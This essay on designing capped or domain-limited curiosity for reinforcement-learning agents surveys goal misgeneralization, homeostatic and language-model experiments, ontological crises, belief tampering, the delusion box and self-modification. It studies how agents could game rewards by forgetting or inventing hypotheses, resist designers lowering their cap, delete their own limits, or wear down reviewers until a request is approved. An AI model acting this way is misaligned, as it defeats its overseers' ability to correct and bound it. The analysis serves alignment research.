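Suppose instead that training goes past the cap. Each episode yields 20 bits, one per step, and the cap is again 10, so the first ten steps earn a reward of 1 each and the last ten earn nothing. If the agent can't tell how much it has learned so far, all 20 steps look the same to it. Its best single prediction of the reward for a bit is then the average, 0.5, and it makes that prediction for every bit, even the thousandth.

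How much harm this does depends on what else the agent could be doing. If another task is worth 0.3 per step, the agent should learn for ten steps, at a reward of 1 each, and then switch. An agent whose capped drive has become a weaker one with no limit, valuing every bit at 0.5, never switches. If the other task is worth 0.7 per step, the best plan is the same, but this agent won't start learning.

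Animals avoid this problem because they can feel how hungry they are. Designers can give an agent a similar signal. The simulated foragers in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022) observe their own internal levels as well as the resources in the nine squares around them. A curious agent could likewise observe how much of its curiosity reward is left. An agent with a good memory might not need this signal, since it could infer that it had reached the cap when a discovery earned nothing.

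However, the agent needs both the meter and the experience of being satiated, so the meter is no use if the allowance never runs out during training. The table shows what an agent would learn about the value of one more bit when it already has 15.

| Longest training episode | Can the agent sense its total? | Learned value of the next bit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 bits | No | 1 |
| 6 bits | Yes | Depends on how it extrapolates |
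| 20 bits | No | 0.5 |
| 20 bits | Yes | 0 |

### Game-playing agents that learned the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate *goal misgeneralization* experimentally. In goal misgeneralization, an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded. *CoinRun* (2023) defines this using two reward functions. The agent behaves like a maximiser of R′ everywhere, but a maximiser of the true reward R would behave the same way only in the training environments. In the example above, R′ is G, the total information gained, and R is min(G, 10).

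In the best-known experiment, an agent had to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues is almost exactly the case of the unreached cap. An agent in a maze collects keys and earns a reward for each chest it opens. Each chest uses up one key, so the agent can open at most min(keys, chests). In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest. In the test mazes there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although this only delayed its reward.

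The screen displayed the keys the agent was carrying, so it had a visible signal that it already had enough. The signal didn't help, presumably because a surplus had never occurred in training. The agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to pick up the keys in the display.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the coin agent's two networks, one for choosing actions and one for estimating value. Across 950 images, the estimated value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. They then made the wall at the end permeable. The value network rated the spot just before the wall most highly, but the agent ran on through the wall in all 114 cases. The two networks had learned different wrong goals. In an agent built this way, the value network could therefore learn a limit without it affecting what the agent does.

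The experimenters trained small networks to play arcade games and created the ambiguity on purpose. The results were consistent across repeated training runs, but they don't show how often a designer would create such an ambiguity by accident. A high cap would make this easy to do, because any training episode that stays below the cap is ambiguous.

### Learners with bounded needs

More recent experiments in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) test bounded goals directly, using small worlds in which an agent moves around a five-by-five grid. In one world, food always earns points. In another, the agent loses points if its food level is too low or too high, and it can observe that level at every step. Most of the learning programs trained for about a million steps in each of 100 separate trials, and the layout changed between episodes. The table gives average scores. DQN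 learns a value function and acts on it directly, while PPO trains a separate network to choose actions.

| Agent | Food always good | Food good up to a point |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten rules | 19.9 | 8.2 |
| DQN (three versions) | 19.9 | −91 to −92 |
| PPO (three versions) | 4.5 to 9.5 | −92 |
| Random actions | 0.9 | −90.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, a language model (one trial) | 20.0 | −92.8 |

DQN did as well as the handwritten rules when more food was always better, and no better than chance when it wasn't. The averages don't show whether an agent overate or starved, so they can't establish that DQN had learned to eat but not to stop. The random agent, which seldom found food, scored about the same. In a version with fixed layouts, some agents trained with a third program, A2C, averaged −92.75, exactly what GPT-4o-mini averaged with changing layouts. This match suggests that they were all doing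 something very simple, such as never eating. The experiment does show that a visible satiety signal and a million steps of practice were not enough for these programs to learn a bounded goal.

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) gives an agent a satiable form of curiosity. The agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It has three needs: seeing new views, grasping objects and opening doors. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows a little with every step, and the agent's reward is the fall in the sum of their squares. That sum starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, so the agent can get at most 0.75 from its needs per episode. The agent is trained with PPO and can observe all three needs.

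When the needs grew slowly, all 20 training runs learned the task, compared with 11 of the 20 runs that had only the task reward. But when the needs grew by 1/30 per step, 18 of 20 runs ended with an agent that kept picking up the key and dropping it. In the runs that Metoyer measured, this habit earned a negative total reward, between −1.27 and −1.54 per episode, because it satisfied the need for grasping while the other two needs rose almost to their maximum.

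The habit disappeared when Metoyer turned off a routine step that rescales the training signal, and it didn't last in a second game. Metoyer's preregistered formula for predicting the habit failed. Whether an agent learns to stop may therefore depend on training details unrelated to the reward function.

In a further test, Metoyer added an action that set all of the needs to zero. Only 2 of 80 runs then learned the task, compared with 71 of 80 without the action. The reward still favored going to the goal. Going there and using the action once or twice was the best strategy and would have earned at least 1.46, while no strategy that neglected the goal could earn more than 0.75. The trained agents earned about 0.7 and chose their actions almost at random. Metoyer therefore describes the result as a failure to learn. The agents had acquired no clear goal, rather than a wrong one. With a penalty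 of 0.1 for each use of the action, all 20 runs learned the task.

The satiable need for new views was also a fairly weak aid to exploration. When it was the only need, 11 of 20 runs learned the task with slow growth and none did with faster growth. With an ordinary novelty bonus, 17 of 20 runs learned it.

### Language models with a bounded target

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models can keep to a bounded target over many steps. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini had to keep an internal level near a target by choosing how much to consume at each step, while random changes pushed the level up and down. Each unit consumed earned one point. If the level was more than 10 units from the target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of the difference. The models saw the current level, the latest rewards and the full history. Each model did ten runs of 100 steps.

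Both models mostly succeeded when they had one level to control, but when they had two independent levels, they sometimes let one level run far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels close to their targets for about 40 steps, then started overconsuming one resource and finished 227 units too high. In another, it consumed 15 units, then 20, then 25, and kept increasing the amount to 325. At that step it earned 325 points for consumption and lost about 110,000 for being 10,984 units above the target.

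The models had handled the same task correctly at the beginning, and their context windows, the amount of text they can take into account, were far from full. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest, among other explanations, that the models may have imitated their own recent answers or may tend to fall back on maximising a single quantity. The steady increases of five units look more like imitation, because supplies were unlimited and a model maximising the quantity could have requested a billion units straight away.

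It is hard to say how common such failures are, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't report overall rates. They also tested only two small models, both now about two years old, and newer ones may do better.

The experiment reveals little about credit assignment in a brain-like agent, because the models read about the limit in their instructions and the rewards were numbers in a text that didn't change the models' internal parameters. A brain-like agent would have to learn the limit from rewards that do change its value function. The experiment is mainly useful for designing tests of such an agent. An agent can respect a limit for 40 steps and then stop doing so, or respect it with one goal but not with two, so a short test with a single goal is weak evidence that the agent will keep to the limit.

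Success would carry over even less well, because a language model that stops at the right point may have learned what "enough" means from human writing, which a brain-like agent that learns from scratch wouldn't have. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes argues that aligning agents trained by reinforcement learning is much harder than aligning today's language models. A reader replied that reinforcement learning plays a growing part in training language models too, so many of the same questions apply. In the companion post, Byrnes similarly says that his argument about reward functions should also hold for future language models if their competence comes overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning.

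### Training past the limit

The obvious remedy is to let the agent experience satiation in training, and even a little may help a lot. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for the coin. But in a maze where cheese had always been in the top right corner, the agent kept using the corner as a guide even after they began moving the cheese around a small region there. It relied on the cheese only when the region was quite large.

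Experience just past a cap also doesn't determine what the agent will expect far beyond it. Suppose the agent trains on totals, G, spread evenly from 0 to 20 bits, with a cap of 10, and its value function is linear. The best fit to the rewards is 2.5 + 0.5 · G, which predicts a reward of 502.5 for a plan that yields 1,000 bits, although the true reward is 10. A more flexible value function could fit the training rewards perfectly, but they would not determine its prediction for 1,000 bits.

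Designers can make satiation common in training by setting low caps. In the laboratory that yields at most 6 bits, they could set the cap to 2, 3 or 5 bits in different episodes and give the agent a meter showing how much is left. The agent would often reach zero on the meter and find that further learning earned no reward. If it learned to stop at zero, it would also stop correctly with a cap of 10 bits, even though it had never learned more than 6 bits in an episode.

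Varying the cap also separates it from things that coincide with it. If an agent always learns 0.2 bits per step and the cap is always 5 bits, the reward always stops after 25 steps. The agent might then learn that curiosity is rewarded for 25 steps, and with faster instruments it could learn thousands of bits in that time. Varying the cap only helps if the agent can see the variation. If the cap is 2 or 6 bits with equal probability and there is no meter, the fifth bit brings a reward of 1 in half of the episodes and nothing in the others, so the agent again learns an average. But if the agent relies on a meter, it may come to care about the reading and find ways to change it.

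For a domain restriction, the equivalent is to include other subjects in training and give no reward for learning about them. Designers can't include every subject, though, and including the most important ones can undermine the restriction. To teach an agent that it gets no reward for learning about human psychology, they would have to let it learn some, which Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal to keep an AI from learning about people is meant to prevent.

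*CoinRun* proposes learning several reward hypotheses instead of one. For the agent with the 10-bit cap, one hypothesis might predict a reward of 8 for step 4 in the larger laboratory, and another a reward of 4. This disagreement could show designers where training had not determined the limit, if one of the hypotheses happened to include a cap. They would still need to repeat their tests many times, because Pihlakas saw DQN agents do notably well in 95% of trials and fail badly in the other 5%.

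Designers also have to decide whether the value function should keep changing after training. If they freeze it, an agent that hasn't learned the limit never will. If they let it change, it will fit the reward function more and more closely, including any errors, such as a filter misclassifying a strategy game as chemistry. Byrnes calls these dangers under-sculpting and over-sculpting the agent's desires, and says he has no elegant solution.

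### Rewards that depend on the agent's thoughts

Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on what an agent does or on the state of the world, and thinks such functions cannot reward some distinctions that matter. For example, a penalty for lying is the same signal as a penalty for getting caught lying, because the code responds only to the lies it detects. Likewise, a penalty for learning beyond the cap in practice penalizes only the learning that the meter records. An agent trained with this penalty could learn that there is nothing wrong with having another program do the research.

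A limit on curiosity could depend on the agent's plans as well as on changes in its beliefs. A separate program would read the agent's internal state and send a negative reward whenever the agent considered a plan to keep learning past its cap. This would correct the agent before it acted, which an ordinary reward can't do.

Byrnes thinks human brains contain something similar. In his example, an innate circuit can react to the sight of a big spider, but not to the knowledge that one is nearby and out of sight. If only visible spiders triggered the negative reward, people would learn to avoid it by closing their eyes. He suggests that the brain also has predictors that learn what tends to accompany the sight of a spider and trigger real negative rewards when someone merely thinks one is near. For a curious agent, passing the cap would be like seeing the spider, and planning to pass it would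 be like knowing the spider is there.

Byrnes expects many versions of this idea to fail. The program that reads the agent's thoughts has to detect plans to keep learning, which is as hard as finding the agent's concept of chemistry. Its rewards would also shape those thoughts. If it detected plans described as "more experiments" but missed those described as "preparing the laboratory", the agent would learn to think of its plans as preparing the laboratory.

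## How new concepts and self-tampering can undo a limit

Suppose an agent has correctly learned to be curious about only one question, and only until it knows the answer. It understands this limit through its present concepts, such as what counts as a material or an answer, and later learning can change those concepts. A capable agent might also alter its own beliefs or the limit itself.

### When a goal no longer fits the agent's concepts

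The *ontology* of an agent is the set of things and states that its model of the world contains. If an agent defines a goal in one ontology and then adopts another, the goal may no longer have a clear meaning. De Blanc called this an *ontological crisis* in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). In his example, an agent that knows only classical physics aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms, and the agent could not then tell which states meet its goal.

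In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes gives the example of a religious person who wants to get into heaven and then stops believing it exists. He also imagines an AI whose goal is to do what a certain person wants. The AI at first thinks of this person as a single rational agent, but later learns that people have contradictory wishes and brains made of neurons, and it isn't obvious what the goal then refers to. Nobody can predict when such a crisis will come. An AI might be scrupulously helpful for seven years, then read a philosophy book, conclude that everything is conscious, and value human lives no more than rocks.

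De Blanc suggests translating the goal. The agent looks for a map from each state of its new model to the states of the old one, and a second map in the other direction.

1. It picks an action and predicts the result in the new model.
2. It translates the starting state into the old model, predicts the result there, and translates that result back.
3. It measures how far apart the two predictions are, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
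4. It does the same in the opposite direction and for what it expects to see, and then chooses the pair of maps with the smallest total distance.

He tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four positions, but it turns out to have five. In the best of ten runs, the map matched each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one, so the agent still wanted to stand at the right-hand end. The map split the new middle position, which had no counterpart, about equally between the second and third old positions.

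Suppose a curiosity limit's designated question was which of the four positions the agent is in, and the agent is now certain that it is in the middle position of five. Translated back into the four positions, its belief is split, with 50% on the second and 50% on the third. No observation can remove that one bit of uncertainty, so a stopping rule that uses the old question would never trigger.

De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states, and the calculation is impractical for large models.

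### A settled question that reopens

Suppose an agent has to find out which of four materials conducts best. The four answers are equally likely, so it has log₂ 4 = 2 bits to learn. It tests the materials, becomes certain that the third one is best, and loses interest.

The agent then discovers that each material can crystallise in eight forms, which conduct differently. If it now takes "material" to mean a particular form, the question has 4 × 8 = 32 possible answers. If it is still sure that the best one is a form of the third material, but has no idea which, its uncertainty is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, more than it had at the beginning. If its tests no longer rule out forms of the other three materials, its uncertainty could be as high as five bits.

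Whether it earns any reward for those three bits depends on how the designers wrote the limit.

| Limit in the reward function | Further reward (bits) |
|---|---|
| Targeted bonus for the question as the agent now understands it | 3 |
| Targeted bonus for the original four answers | 0 |
| Lifetime cap of 2 bits | 0 |
| Lifetime cap of 10 bits | 3 |
| Stopping rule that the code checks again at every step | 3 |
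| Stopping rule that closes the question for good | 0 |

Even where the reward is zero, the agent may start investigating again, because it acts on its value function. It learned to value finding out which material conducts best, and it now judges that it no longer knows. If its value function keeps learning at the rate of 0.1 used earlier, the agent gets its answer after three unrewarded bits, which reduce its interest by only about 27%.

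In this case the agent is probably right to go back to work, since an engineer would want to know which form to use. But the process can repeat without end, even for a question that began with four answers. If each form has eight variants with different impurities, the agent has another three bits to learn, and ten such discoveries would add 30 bits.

Aslanides and colleagues found that the same world can satisfy an agent quickly or slowly, depending on the agent's hypotheses. Their information-seeking agents explored mazes in which one tile dispensed rewards. In one version, the agent knew everything about a 10 by 10 maze except the dispenser's location, so it had at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, to learn. Once it found the dispenser, it had nothing left to learn and wandered at random. In another version, the agent was also uncertain about the walls and about how often a dispenser paid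 out. It passed the dispenser early and kept exploring. After 440 steps it had seen over 90% of the maze and was still gaining information from tiles it had already visited. The researchers chose the hypotheses in both versions, but a general agent would move from the first set of hypotheses to the second by itself.

### How a subject area widens

The meaning of a domain restriction can change in the same way. Suppose an agent is curious only about solar-cell materials. It learns from quantum chemistry that the properties of these materials depend on how their electrons behave. If it comes to think of its subject as the behaviour of electrons in matter, the subject also includes every other material and the chemistry of the human body. Broadening the subject once more would extend it to physics in general.

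After a reinterpretation, the agent values the new subjects for their own sake, rather than studying them because they are useful. By contrast, an agent that learns about a university administrator to get into the laboratories has no interest in her once it is inside.

The amount left to learn can grow greatly. Suppose the agent studies which combinations of five elements, out of ten used in solar cells, form a stable compound. There are 252 combinations, so at one experiment per minute it would finish in about four hours. With about 100 elements to choose from, there would be 75 million combinations and the work would take 143 years, which would give the agent a reason to build more laboratories.

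A cap on bits also depends on concepts, although it seems safer because it doesn't refer to any subject matter. An agent that has learned to gain no more than 100 bits needs some idea of what counts as itself. If it starts 50 copies of itself, it might regard each copy as a separate agent with its own allowance, for a total of 5,000 bits. It might equally regard them all as one agent, in which case the cap holds.

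Reinterpretation can also narrow an interest or end it. An agent might conclude that "solar-cell material" isn't a real category, much as the person in Byrnes's example concludes that there is no heaven. The agent would then have nothing to be curious about, which is safe but useless.

### Forgetting, inventing and dropping hypotheses

So far the agent's concepts have changed as a side effect of learning. An agent that can edit its own memory could also change its beliefs to earn reward. It has three ways to do this, which the game with a ball in one of 16 boxes illustrates.

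- *Forgetting.* The agent knows where the ball is. It erases this knowledge and searches the boxes again.
- *Inventing.* The agent knows where the ball is. It makes up 16 other explanations for what it saw, divides half of its belief equally among them, and then makes an observation that refutes them all.
- *Dropping.* The agent doesn't know where the ball is. It deletes 15 of the 16 boxes from its hypotheses without opening any.

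The table gives the total reward for each trick, in bits and without discounting.

| What the code rewards | Forgetting | Inventing | Dropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain from each observation | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Fall in entropy at each observation | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Fall in entropy at every step, including edits | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Fall below the lowest entropy reached so far | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Fall in entropy in a separate model that the agent can't edit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

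The first two formulas ignore the edit, so the agent can restore its uncertainty without penalty and earn reward for removing it again. The next two count the edit. Forgetting then loses the agent four bits of reward under one formula and sets no new low in uncertainty under the other, so relearning only brings it back to where it was. But the agent can earn the full reward by editing its uncertainty away.

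Counting every change of belief as information gain is worst of all. If an agent is 99% sure where the ball is and resets its belief to equal probabilities, it earns 5.9 bits, the distance between the two beliefs. It earns another 3.9 bits for finding the ball and becoming 99% sure again, so it gets more reward for forgetting the ball's location than for learning it.

The last row describes a program outside the agent that records the agent's observations and works out what an honest learner would believe. Edits don't affect that program, but it needs its own hypotheses and must interpret whatever the agent observes. This is easy for a ball in a box, but for open-ended research the program would have to be about as capable as the agent.

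A lifetime cap limits the total under any of these formulas, provided the agent can't reset the count. If the count is stored in the memory that the agent erases, each erasure also restores the full allowance.

An agent's beliefs can go wrong without deliberate editing. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) studies an information-gain reward for language models that look up documents. A misleading document can leave such a model more uncertain. A document that makes the model confident of a wrong answer is more worrying for a limit, because it lowers the model's entropy just as a good document does, and an agent that chooses its own reading could learn to prefer such documents.

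Whether a brain-like agent would want to tamper with its beliefs depends on what it has learned to value. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI*, Byrnes thinks an AI that values human flourishing wouldn't make itself falsely believe that people are flourishing. He says that if a supervillain threatened to blow up the moon, he wouldn't make himself believe that the moon is a paper circle taped to his ceiling, because he would judge that plan by what he values now. A reader replied that humans deceive themselves this way all the time. By Byrnes's reasoning, an agent that values knowing where the ball is would refuse to forget it. But an agent that values the experience of finding out might choose to forget, like someone who waits to reread a detective novel until the ending has faded.

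### The delusion box

An agent that can't edit its beliefs may still control what it sees. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, represent this with a *delusion box*, a device between the agent and the world that alters the agent's observations using any program the agent gives it. They asked which of four ideal agents modelled on AIXI would use it.

An agent that maximises reward has the box display the highest possible reward, 1, at every step. If it expects an average reward of r without the box, it will start using the box once it assigns the box's existence a probability above 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. For r = 0.5, that threshold is 67%. An agent with a goal defined by what it observes has the box display the shortest sequence of observations that satisfies the goal, and an agent whose goal is to predict correctly has it display something predictable.

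The knowledge-seeking agent is the exception because it tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can, and watching the output of its own program doesn't help it do that. Suppose 1,000 of the worlds it considers possible contain a delusion box. The output can show the agent that it is in one of these worlds, but not which one, so it has to look at the real world to narrow them down further.

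The result depends on several assumptions. The agents are not necessarily computable, and every possible world is a deterministic program. The lack of randomness matters because this version of the knowledge-seeking agent seeks improbable observations, so a box wired to a source of noise might well attract it. Ring and Orseau claim only that a variant that already knows the true world when it plans won't use the box *consistently*. They only expect the learning agent to behave similarly, and they describe their reasoning as arguments rather than proofs. The box alters observations but not memory, so the result doesn't cover an agent that can forget.

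Their knowledge-seeking agent also has no limit. If designers instead reward an agent once, for seeing a sign that its question is settled, it resembles the goal-seeking agent, which does use the box. It could use the box to show itself a message in which a panel of experts accepts its answer. A capped bonus for information about the question keeps more of the knowledge-seeking agent's protection against self-deception, because the agent learns nothing from a reading it knows it forged and so gets no reward for it.

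Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. They judge an agent by whether it does what its utility function was meant to make it do, which is not the same as being safe. When the world could rewrite the agents' code, the knowledge-seeking agent also tried to prevent this so that it could keep learning. An agent with capped curiosity would no longer have that reason to protect its code once it reached the cap.

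One defence against the delusion box makes ontological crises more likely. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes defining an agent's goal in terms of its model of the world rather than its observations. For example, he cares whether his dogs are happy, and he believes they are resting in the kitchen although he can't see them. A film of happy dogs would not satisfy him, because he knows it is a film. He shows in two examples that such agents avoid the delusion box, but does not prove it in general. Since the agent has to learn its model, the designers can only describe what the goal refers to and hope that something in the model matches. Hibbard acknowledges that there may be no match, in which case the agent fails or keeps looking for one.

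De Blanc considered defining an agent's goal purely by its observations, which would avoid ontological crises because the agent's sensors stay the same whatever it believes. He rejected this because observations are only a proxy for what designers care about, and the agent may manipulate them.

### Whether an agent would keep its own limit

A common argument says that an agent that understands its limit and can change it won't do so, because it is more likely to achieve its present goals if its future self still has them. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves that whether this holds depends on how the agent evaluates the future. The paper describes three kinds of agent, which can be compared in a case where each has reached a cap of 100 bits, could delete the cap, and could then learn another 1,000 bits.

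- A *hedonistic* agent judges the future by the goals it will have then. Without the cap it would value those bits at 1,000, so it deletes the cap. It would do better still to give itself full marks for everything, and Everitt and colleagues prove that this is the best policy for such an agent. Afterwards it might care only about staying switched on.
- An *ignorant* agent judges by its present goals but doesn't foresee that deleting the cap will change what it does later. It is indifferent, and may delete the cap by accident.
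- A *realistic* agent judges by its present goals and foresees the change. By its present goals the extra 1,000 bits are worth nothing, so it has no reason to delete the cap.

Everitt and colleagues prove that every later version of a realistic agent will still act optimally by the agent's original goals. This guarantee is weak for an agent that is at its cap and wants nothing else. All actions are then equally good by its original goals, including deleting the cap and everything an uncapped successor would do, so the agent has no reason to either remove the cap or keep it.

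A small penalty for learning changes this. If each bit learned carries a penalty of 0.01, an uncapped successor would go on to learn 1,000 bits, incurring a total penalty of 10 with no benefit under the agent's present goals. A realistic agent would therefore keep the cap. It would also keep the cap if it had a competing goal that the successor would neglect.

An agent's other goals can also give it a reason to remove the cap. Suppose an agent at its cap also wants to invent a better solar cell. It estimates its chance of success at 20% with the cap and 30% if it were endlessly curious, because it would notice more. Judged by its capped curiosity, it loses nothing by deleting the cap, and its chance of success rises, so it deletes the cap. However, this assumes that a competent agent needs to feel curious to do good research, which Byrnes doubts. If he is right, the agent would be more likely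 to remove its curiosity drive than the cap. Everitt and colleagues likewise warn that realistic agents may turn themselves into agents that don't explore, because exploring usually lowers the reward they expect. An agent that tightened its limit to zero in this way might be stuck with a wrong view of the world.

An agent can also have preferences about its own preferences. Byrnes's example is an AI that values obeying the law but doesn't value the fact that it does. It would be motivated to change itself, either by hacking into its own code or by steering its thoughts so that credit assignment rewards the wrong concept. He expects the two kinds of preference to agree usually, because an agent that wants to obey the law can see that continuing to want this will lead it to obey. But people are often in conflict with themselves, which he thinks is almost always because of pride or shame about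 how others see them. Since people admire curiosity, an AI with similar feelings might be ashamed of losing interest in things and try to become more curious. It might also regard its curiosity as a bad habit.

Over time, an agent's goals may undermine its limits. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* lists the related risk that desires about future outcomes may gradually crowd out desires to act in a certain way, such as honestly. A disposition to stop when one has learned enough is closer to a desire to act in a certain way. An agent with ambitious goals would repeatedly find stopping inconvenient, and each time it would have a reason to reinterpret or remove the limit.

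An agent that preserves its goals also preserves any mistakes in them. Suppose designers find that a cap of 100 bits is too high and want to lower it to 50. An agent that has learned 40 bits stands to lose half of its allowance, and a realistic agent would resist. Designers may find the cap easiest to correct once the agent has reached 100 bits, because it then has nothing to lose, but by that point the correction no longer matters.

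### Defences against reinterpretation

The simplest defence is to fix the question in the original model. The reward code keeps the list of four materials, translates whatever the agent learns into those terms, and gives no reward for distinguishing between crystal forms. This works well when each new answer belongs to exactly one old answer, but badly when a new concept falls partly under several old ones, as with the middle of the corridor, or when the best material depends on the temperature and the original question has no single answer. De Blanc would have the programmer translate the goal into every ontology the agent might adopt before switching the agent on, but that requires knowing the possible ontologies in advance. His search also gave different results from different starting points, so two equally careful translations might differ.

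Designers could let people decide instead, by requiring the agent to ask before it redefines its question or subject. People could then approve the crystal forms and reject quantum chemistry, but they would have to understand what they are approving. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 15. Conclusion*, Byrnes expects future AIs to have concepts that humans can't understand without years of study, or at all. The agent would also have to notice that it is redefining something, which is unlikely if its concepts shift a little every day.

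An agent that wants to widen its subject can keep asking reviewers for permission. If they correctly reject 95% of unjustified requests, the chance that at least one of 50 gets through is 92%. Rewarding the agent for approval would make this worse. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes describes an AI rewarded according to human feedback that decides to kidnap people to get good feedback. Approval is a much better safeguard for an agent that doesn't care what the reviewers decide, which might be true of an agent whose question is closed.

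A conservative rule would avoid most requests. When a concept becomes ambiguous, the agent lists the reasonable interpretations and counts something as part of its subject only if it fits all of them. If "solar-cell chemistry" might mean solar-cell materials, electrons in matter or physics, only discoveries about solar-cell materials count. A question stays closed if it is closed under at least one reasonable interpretation. The agent in the earlier example would then leave the crystal forms alone, and its designers could ask about them in a new question.

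This rule can stop research too early, but that is usually the less harmful mistake, because people can restart an agent that has lost interest more easily than they can stop one that hasn't. The rule's main weakness is that the agent draws up the list. If a reinterpretation has already changed how the agent thinks, it may no longer consider the original meaning reasonable. The rule also applies only to what the agent wants to learn, so the agent may still use dangerous methods even within the narrowest interpretation of its subject.

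Designers could also inspect the agent's concepts from outside and intervene when the concept behind the limit changes. The entry *Ontological crisis* on the forum LessWrong suggests that developers might detect some changes and fix them safely, depending on how far the agent has re-evaluated its preferences. They would have to know what the concepts they inspected stood for. In his post on mediocre alignment, Byrnes asks how anyone can tell whether a pattern of activity in the agent stands for human flourishing or for a person saying the words "human flourishing". In a curious agent, the pattern that ends its interest might likewise stand for having the answer or for having written "solved" in a report. The difference would show only when the agent wrote "solved" without having the answer.

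Inspection would also have to continue for as long as the agent learns. A summary of *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* lists scale, continual learning and competitive pressure as unsolved obstacles to relying on inspection alone. Stopping the agent from learning new concepts would remove the need for constant inspection, but a research agent that can't form new concepts would be of little use.
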